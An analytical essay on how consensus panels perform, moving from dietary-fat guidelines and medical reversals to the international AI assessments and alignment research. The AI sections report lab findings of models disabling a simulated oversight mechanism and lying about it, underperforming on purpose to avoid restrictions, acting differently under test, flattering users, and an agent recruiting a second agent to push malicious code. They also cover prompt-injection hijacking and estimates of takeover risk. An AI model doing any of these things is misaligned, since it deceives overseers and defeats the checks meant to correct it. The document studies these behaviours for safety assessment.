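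*Dietary Goals for the United States*, published in 1977 by a Senate committee under George McGovern, advised Americans to cut total fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, and saturated fat to 10%. Committee staff wrote the goals after public hearings, so they were not a consensus statement by scientists. In 1980 a National Academies board declined to set similar limits for healthy people, though critics pointed to some members' ties to the food industry.

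A scientific panel at the NIH consensus conference of 10–12 December 1984 declared it "established beyond a reasonable doubt" that lowering high LDL cholesterol would reduce heart attacks. It advised everyone over the age of two to follow the limits of 30% of calories from total fat and less than 10% from saturated fat.

In the trial that most influenced the panel, about 3,800 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for seven years. Those on the drug had 19% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths, but total deaths were almost equal, at 68 and 71. Applying this result to the diets of women, children and people with normal cholesterol required assumptions that the trial had not tested. In a *Lancet* article called "Consensus or nonsensus conferences on coronary heart disease", the cardiologist Michael Oliver complained that the organisers had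 picked panellists whose conclusion was predictable.

The panel was nevertheless right about cholesterol. In trials from 1994 onward, statins, which lower LDL much further, reduced heart attacks and, in people at high risk, deaths.

The advice on total fat did worse. The Women's Health Initiative also ran a trial of a low-fat diet in 48,835 women and reported the results in 2006. The share of calories from fat was about 8 percentage points lower in the diet group than in the comparison group. After an average of eight years, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.97 (0.90 to 1.06), and strokes did not fall either. Few women reached the target of 20% of calories from fat, so a stricter diet might have had more effect. But the trial was a fair test of what people can manage with a lot of help, and most people who read a guideline get less help than these women did.

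The trial was a poor test of the advice on saturated fat. The women cut saturated fat by only about 3 percentage points, and they also cut unsaturated fats, such as those in vegetable oils. Replacing butter with vegetable oil lowers LDL cholesterol, but replacing it with white bread may do little for the heart.

By 2005 US guidelines had relaxed the limit on total fat to 35% of calories. In 2015 the government's advisory committee proposed dropping the limit and focusing on the type of fat. The January 2016 guidelines had no key recommendation to limit total fat, but kept the 10% limit on saturated fat.

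The best summary of the trials on saturated fat is a Cochrane review by Lee Hooper and colleagues, updated in 2020. They combined 15 trials that lasted at least two years and found that cutting saturated fat reduced cardiovascular events by 17% (confidence interval 2 to 30%). They rated this evidence as moderate certainty. They found little or no effect on deaths.

Sceptics point to the result for deaths and to some of the individual trials. In the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which began in 1968, researchers replaced saturated fat with corn oil in the meals of more than 9,000 people living in institutions. Cholesterol fell but deaths did not, and a full analysis appeared only in 2016, after other researchers recovered the old data. Defenders reply that many participants were on the diet for too short a time to benefit, and that the trials with the largest falls in cholesterol tended to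 show the largest reductions in heart disease. The limit on saturated fat has not been overturned, but the evidence for a modest benefit is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 10%.

The January 2026 guidelines kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories. They also recommended full-fat dairy products and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking fats. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, so someone who follows the dairy advice and cooks with butter has little room left for meat or cheese.

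### How often recommendations fail

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) tried to measure how often consensus advice on heart disease fails, which two famous cases can't show. They took 619 top-class recommendations, which tell doctors they should use a treatment or procedure, from 11 US heart guidelines. They looked for each one in the guideline's next edition.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Still in the next edition | 95% confidence interval |
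|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 83.2 to 95.3% |
| One trial, or observational studies | 81.0% | 74.8 to 86.3% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 65.8 to 80.5% |
| All 619 | 80.0% | 76.6 to 83.1% |

The new editions of the guidelines downgraded or reversed 9.2% of the recommendations and omitted another 10.8%. Among recommendations based on several trials, only 3.8% were downgraded or reversed, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The share of recommendations retained ranged from 15% to 94% across guidelines.

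A recommendation can disappear without having been wrong, for instance when a better treatment replaces it. According to Penn Today, published by the university where Neuman works, new research seldom explained the downgrades. Many seem to have come from experts reading the same studies differently. A recommendation's survival doesn't prove it was right either, because advice based on opinion can last for decades if nobody runs a trial.

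Few recommendations in heart guidelines have the kind of evidence most likely to last. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 American and European guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% of their recommendations had the highest level of evidence, while 46.0% had the lowest, expert opinion.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. It classed 146 of these (40.2%) as reversals, meaning that the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38.0%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

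*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in cancer journals, which is 4% of all trials and about 13% of those testing established practices.

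None of these percentages is the error rate of consensus statements, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They are more likely to run an expensive trial of a practice they doubt, and a leading journal may prefer a surprising result.

Suppose panels have issued 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Researchers run trials on 50 of the wrong ones and 75 of the sound ones. Even if every trial gives the right answer, 50 of the 125 trials, or 40%, will overturn a recommendation. The true error rate could also be higher than the trials suggest, if doctors refuse to test the practices they believe in most.

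Many of the reversed practices had never been in a consensus statement. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in a guideline or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. Some reversals may themselves be wrong, because a single trial can miss a real benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or the researchers found no review.

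Counting changes in guidelines avoids some of these problems. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics in digestive medicine and found only 11 reversals. They counted a reversal only if the new edition contradicted the old advice without putting another recommendation in its place. This method also can't detect mistaken advice that nobody has tested. *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline* (2024) found that more than two-thirds of the practices recommended in NIH's pandemic guidelines never had a robust test. Of those that researchers tested in randomised trials, one in three was a mistake.

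One of the 11 reversals in digestive medicine involved pentoxifylline, a drug for severe hepatitis caused by alcohol. A European liver association recommended it for some patients in 2012, citing three trials, and withdrew the advice in 2018, citing four. One trial, cited both times, had suggested that the drug prevented kidney failure but had not shown that patients lived longer. The 2012 panel emphasised the kidney result.

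## What the international AI assessments have done so far

The first international assessments of AI come from two bodies. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The other is a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The assessments are less than two years old, but some of their findings are already out of date.

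### Two bodies, one chair

The first edition of the safety report appeared in January 2025, short updates followed that autumn, and the second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, which a team of more than 30 people writes. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, so governments can't block wording they dislike.

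The 2026 list of nominators includes China and 28 other countries, but not the United States, whose government has more power over the leading AI companies than any other. American expertise is still well represented. Many of the writers work at US universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all supplied reviewers.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both supporters and critics called the panel an "IPCC for AI". The comparison is loose, because governments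 approve the IPCC's summaries but have no vote on this panel's text.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. It released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after meeting for three days in person and more than 60 times online. A full report is due in 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
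|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 members with two co-chairs |
| Responsible for the text | The chair | The panel |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
| Outside review | Specialists, companies and civil society | None described for the preliminary report |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks, excluding military uses |
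| Support staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN technology office and other UN agencies |

The two bodies overlap considerably. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel were senior advisers on the February report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, much as a scientific society's statement adds little evidence if it relies on the IPCC.

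### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need to have, at the same time, the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems show early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

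Most of those early signs come from laboratory tests. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. These results show that models can behave this way, but they are poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, since the instruction in the first experiment encourages rule-breaking.

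A harmful tendency could also arise by accident. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal despite doing well in training.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. The experts disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts hold each view.

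The UN panel is more alarmed and gives less detail. Its report warns that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy, and that current oversight can't manage this risk adequately. It also finds that agents already violate instructions in some cases. It does not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, or repeat the February finding that current systems lack the abilities it would require.

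Some of the panel's sourcing is also weak. The panel states that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped" and cites a paper from 2015. The statement may well be true, but a paper that old can't show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

The co-chairs used stronger language in public. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high. The panel's summary warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't make that judgement about humanity as a whole. Journalists could easily have mistaken her opinion for a finding that 40 scientists and experts had agreed on.

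### How well safeguards work

Both bodies consider technical safeguards useful but unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe 17 of them, including these:

| Safeguard | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Teaches the model helpful behaviour | Can encourage flattery or deception |
| Training against attacks | Makes misuse harder | Some attacks still succeed |
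| Filters on requests and answers | Reduce accidents and misuse | Some attacks get past them |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Helps people spot misleading behaviour | Models can learn to hide it |
| Monitoring the model's internal activity | An efficient way to detect deception | Not yet reliable |
| Human approval of decisions | Essential in some dangerous settings | People trust the system too readily or can't keep up |

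Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. Bengio and colleagues suggest using several safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses. This works best if the safeguards fail for different reasons. A model that has learned to recognise tests could defeat several safeguards at once.

They also point out that developers can't give the kind of numerical assurance that engineers give in older safety-critical industries. For example, nobody can yet state with confidence that a model will take a particular harmful action less than once in a million uses.

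The UN panel emphasises that companies control much of the evidence on AI safety. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel also reports that attackers could hijack popular coding agents by planting harmful commands in documents that the agents read. The highest success rate found was 84%, which is not typical.

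### Uncertainty and disagreement

Neither body sets out a calibrated scale like the IPCC's. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate" many kinds of cognitive work, but they don't give a probability for "likely". They call content filters "very effective" and the filtering of training data "effective" without defining either term. Their table of what AI can and can't do begins "Most experts agree", but they don't cite a poll or otherwise explain how they know this.

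Sections of the International AI Safety Report list what researchers don't know, and an asterisk marks references that come from AI companies. A reader can see from the asterisks how much of the evidence on deceptive behaviour comes from the companies whose models are in question.

The UN panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous") agreement with its findings. No member has to endorse every point, so this is consensus in its weakest sense. The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements among scientists, and the panel does so for economic forecasts, which range from a barely noticeable effect to a tenfold rise in output. But readers can't tell which findings the members themselves disputed. The panel gives seven examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and loss of control is not among them.

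The February report makes an even weaker claim to consensus. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair, who is responsible for it, so it is closer to a very large literature review with many referees than to a consensus statement.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

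Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need extra checks based on how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that a model can also improve by using more computing power while answering, which these rules don't measure. In 2025, companies faced the opposite risk of acting too late, when several could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards before anyone had settled the question.

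The UN panel borrows the idea and puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting. Some of the delay in getting evidence is avoidable, though. A study of how chatbots affect children over ten years can't be sped up, but companies could publish the results of their safety tests now. Both bodies complain that developers withhold such information.

Another response is to assess what may happen next as well as what studies have already found. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used new work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The OECD described four possible paths for AI up to 2030:

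- Progress stalls, and AI remains unreliable at tasks that take people hours.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant.
- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

The OECD considers all four outcomes plausible and gives no probabilities. The range is wide enough that it probably includes what will happen, but a minister can't tell from it which outcome to prepare for first.

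In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median answer from experts in AI forecasting was 20%, while forecasters with a strong general record said 8%. Readers learn more from these two figures than from a statement that experts disagree, and other people can check the forecasts later.

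### How quickly the findings aged

The February report covers research published before December 2025. One of its main measures of progress is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours. These lengths had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, by 2030 agents would complete tasks that take a human expert several days.

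By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The seven-month doubling trend held up better than the two-hour figure, since two hours doubled every seven months becomes almost seven hours after a year, close to a working day. But a graph in the United Nations report shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, which would give about 12 hours, so the seven-month figure was probably out of date when the February report appeared.

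Forecasts went out of date even faster. Experts had given even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The UN panel reported a score of 88% in July 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) gives 94% for September. The forecasts and the later scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but that could not explain such a large difference.

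The UN panel's own figures were out of date within a few months. In July it reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. In November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2%. Anthropic's model could use tools, which may account for part of the increase.

An outdated test score does little harm if readers check its date, but it matters more when a broader conclusion depends on it. Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. That reason is now much weaker. Their chart of the skills an AI would need to copy itself used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were already about 21 and 12 months old in February. This does not prove that today's systems could escape control, since they would also need several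 other abilities. But someone who quotes the February conclusion in December is relying on tests of models that companies have since replaced several times.

The obvious remedy is to publish more often, and the UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke points out that these briefs will receive less scientific scrutiny. The IPCC's cycles of six or seven years allow thorough review but would be too slow to track AI.

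### Two other documents from 2025

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities grew out of a conference in April 2025. It sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Researchers can agree on research priorities more easily than on findings, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still want the same experiments.

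The Tech Policy Press article *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* argues that the Singapore Consensus and the safety report have largely moved "in isolation". However, Bengio helped write both, and the February report cites the Singapore Consensus.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* in March 2025. The panel covered 17 topics and surveyed researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people across most intellectual work. Readers can use the survey to compare the panel's opinions with those of a wider group, which neither of the larger assessments made possible. But the answers don't reflect later progress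 in AI, and the researchers who chose to respond may not represent the field.

### Criticism of the UN panel

Critics have questioned both the panel's independence and its description of AI. Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries at the UN, notes that the resolution creating the panel didn't settle how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. Governments had disagreed about how much say they should have, so they agreed on a vague text. He also reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The US National Academies' policy normally bars people from a committee if they work for a company with a direct financial stake in its findings. None of the February report's writers lists a leading AI company as an employer.

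*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the report does not establish the panel's independence because readers can't see what happens when members disagree or how the panel manages their interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Oweke's four members are the clearer problem, because a job at a company is usually a closer tie than a connection to its funder.

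According to the panel's report, members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise should stop an employer from dictating the report's wording, but it doesn't help readers find out who has a financial interest in which findings.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". An earlier OECD definition referred to objectives set by humans, but the panel's mentions neither objectives nor people. As an example, he cites the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", which omits that companies trained them in ways that rewarded flattery and then released them.

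He is right about that sentence, and the wording matters because governments may copy the definition into law. But he overstates the case when he argues that the report effectively leaves out the people responsible. The panel states that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". He also accuses the panel of ignoring the limits of AI tests, but it explains that models may have memorised the answers or may recognise that they are being tested.

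The panel also strays from its mandate, which is to inform policy without prescribing it. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments and developers, and says a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN’s Vision Entrenches It* argues that such a fund would leave those countries dependent on foreign chips, cloud services and models. These may all be good ideas, but a scientific panel created by the UN is badly placed to recommend a larger role for the UN.

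## Could alignment research support a formal consensus assessment?

A formal assessment of alignment research would be much narrower than the existing international AI assessments. Bengio and colleagues devote eight of their report's about 150 pages to loss of control and twelve to technical safeguards. A panel that covered only alignment could examine individual claims as closely as a guideline panel examines a drug. Whether that would work depends on the research, the people available and how fast AI changes.

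### What a panel would need

The biggest obstacle is probably a lack of independent replication. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for signs of good research practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim.

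This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0 to 28%. The measure can also undercount independent checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that another team carries out later. A panel would need to search for later replications before deciding that a result had none.

AI may make replication easier. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that replicated claims from multiple papers. But it failed on several papers whose results its developers had good reason to trust, so a failed replication by Faraday is not yet evidence against a paper.

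Researchers also need access to the systems they study, and commercial models change or disappear. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), researchers repeated experiments from software engineering papers and could not reproduce any of the results they tested with models that were still available. Alignment researchers often use the same commercial models. The most capable models are even harder to study because, according to the United Nations report, leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. A panel would probably have to work through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests some leading models.

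Alignment research is also weak on shared measures. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which examines security research on language models, warns that researchers often apply findings from one model to larger and more capable models without testing those models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) notes that tests need adjusting for particular models as the tasks become too easy. A panel therefore can't simply average scores from different years, the way reviewers might average results from similar drug trials.

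Finding independent experts is difficult but possible. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped invent training on human feedback at OpenAI, later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Few people know alignment better, but his board seat would normally bar him from a National Academies committee on the subject.

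But such a committee needs only 10 to 20 members. By comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* recruited 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant problem. It cautions that researchers at leading AI companies may have had the time and resources to develop stronger ideas. The committee could hear from those researchers as witnesses without giving them a part in its decisions.

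Producing an assessment quickly enough is harder. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. By then the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete had probably doubled. A six-year IPCC cycle would cover at least ten such doublings.

Narrow questions would make an assessment faster. A broad question such as "Is AI safe?" would take years to answer, and few people would be satisfied with the result. A narrow question names a training method, something to compare it with, and a kind of behaviour, so that a small group can read all the relevant studies and update its answer when new ones appear.

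### Rating three claims

No assessment body has formally rated the three claims below. Applying the IPCC's and GRADE's rules to them gives roughly these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | IPCC confidence | GRADE certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human approval makes models flatter users | Medium | High | High | Moderate |
| Models behave differently when they recognise a test | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
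| Present training methods would leave far more capable systems beyond human control | Limited | Low | None assigned | Very low |

**Flattery.** In training on human approval, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce ones that score well. If people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, the model will learn to be agreeable. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

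Experiments support this explanation. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views, and sometimes preferred well-written flattery to the truth. Some kinds of flattery increased during training, though models already flattered users to some extent before it began. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the updated model flattered users too much. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

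Under GRADE, evidence from a controlled experiment on a model could reasonably start at high certainty, like evidence from a randomised trial. The rating drops to moderate for indirectness, because the best experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and developers now train against flattery. The number of models tested also matters more than the number of answers, because a thousand answers from one model are good evidence about that model but weak evidence about others.

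The United Nations report links flattery by chatbots to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This link is a separate claim and needs its own rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to rate causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. The same rule would prevent strong evidence about training from making the evidence about harm look stronger than it is.

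**Recognising tests.** Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano went further and said that systems already adjust to what they infer an evaluator wants (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments that Apollo Research, a safety lab, published with OpenAI in 2025. Models covertly broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested than when they weren't.

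There is little doubt that this happens in some models. The general claim deserves only medium confidence because few experiments have tested cause and effect directly, and OpenAI helped test its own models. The rating under GRADE falls from high to low because the experiments used staged situations and because researchers partly judged whether a model had recognised a test from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

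This claim affects how other claims are rated, because a model that knows it is being tested resembles a trial patient who knows which drug they are taking. A pass is still some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it would be from a model that couldn't recognise the test. Navaie suggests that a pass could even be evidence that a model is deceiving its testers. That can't be true as a general rule, because if a pass and a failure were both evidence of danger, researchers would learn nothing from the test.

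**Control of far more capable systems.** The evidence for this claim comes from today's models. Field reports an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute that Christiano described in a lecture. In it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to convince the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable. Like a medical case report, this shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs or what a much more capable system would do.

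Some of the evidence is hopeful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that AI systems working as researchers found ways to reduce ten known alignment problems. But the tests only approximated real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Combined safeguards protect much less if they fail together. Suppose a developer uses three safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail in the same situations, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how far the techniques' failures overlap. Their analysis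 can identify shared weaknesses, but it can't supply failure rates for systems that don't yet exist.

Loss of control is too poorly understood to receive a confidence level under the IPCC's rules, so assessors would report only "limited evidence, low agreement". GRADE reviewers would downgrade the evidence to the lowest rating, because the studies cover different systems from the ones in question and mostly measure lapses in tests rather than loss of control.

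### Where the scales fail

Both results are correct under the rules, but they could mislead a minister. "Very low certainty" only means the evidence can't settle the question, but it sounds like "probably false". The opposite claim, that present methods would keep such systems under control, would get the same rating.

Climate scientists can also make predictions about conditions nobody has observed, because the physics of heat and radiation still applies in a warmer world and they can test their models against past changes in climate. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's goals and behaviour change as it becomes more capable. A method could work on ten successive models and fail on the eleventh because it is the first that can reliably deceive its testers. The outcome also depends on what developers do in the meantime.

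A panel could probably give high confidence to the claim if it were reworded as "Nobody has shown that present methods would control far more capable systems," because that is a statement about existing research. It would also be useful to a government, especially one that thinks developers should have to demonstrate safety before they build such systems.

That wording has the drawback of leaving out how likely a loss of control is. It also favours caution. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that authors can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing a real danger, and that each choice emphasises different information. A panel on alignment would have to make this choice openly, because it would largely determine what readers took from the third claim.

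### How far apart the experts are

Christiano's warning is much more specific than anything a panel could currently agree on. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world in a way that people couldn't stop. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

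Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. His warning is more striking because, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

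Other prominent researchers disagree with him and with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Surveys give figures in between, including those that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports for AI researchers in 2023.

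| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 99% |
| LeCun | The same | Effectively 0% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI within five years | About 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards |
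| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years at full speed | About 50% |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far short of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's 46% among estimates of extinction risk, but in a 2023 blog post he gave that figure as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

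The answer also depends on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a version of the 2023 survey's question, and their average estimate was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years after the survey's respondents. A panel's organisers could produce almost any average by choosing its members.

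*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Among other figures, it cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. Many of them may still think the threat deserves attention, since people buy insurance against much smaller risks. There may be a consensus that the problem is worth working on, but not on how likely a catastrophe is.

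### What the forecasting record adds

Nobody can check these estimates yet, but enough time has passed to check some of the experts' other predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

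In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. Most forecasters expected agents to reach an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and agents reached it in April.

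A panel that adopted the experts' median view in early 2025 would therefore have told governments to expect much slower progress. Later panels might have been slow to correct that forecast, because groups of experts tend to stick too closely to earlier figures. Company leaders' better forecasting record also poses a problem for a panel that excludes people with financial interests, though the panel could ask these leaders for forecasts without letting them write the findings.

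Todd's results don't show that the experts are also underestimating the danger. An expert can be wrong about how soon AI will prove a theorem but still judge correctly whether people can control it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust long timelines, and it makes the third claim more urgent, though not more certain.

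### For and against an "IPCC for AI"

The best argument for an international assessment is that most governments can't judge the evidence themselves. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without an independent account, they have to rely largely on AI companies. A shared assessment would also give negotiators a common starting point, which is one of the main benefits governments get from the IPCC.

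*Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an AI panel would repeat the IPCC's faults. It lists pressure to conform, neglect of sceptics, and governments filling author teams with people who share their views. It also describes the IPCC as too pessimistic, although the IPCC has made errors in both directions.

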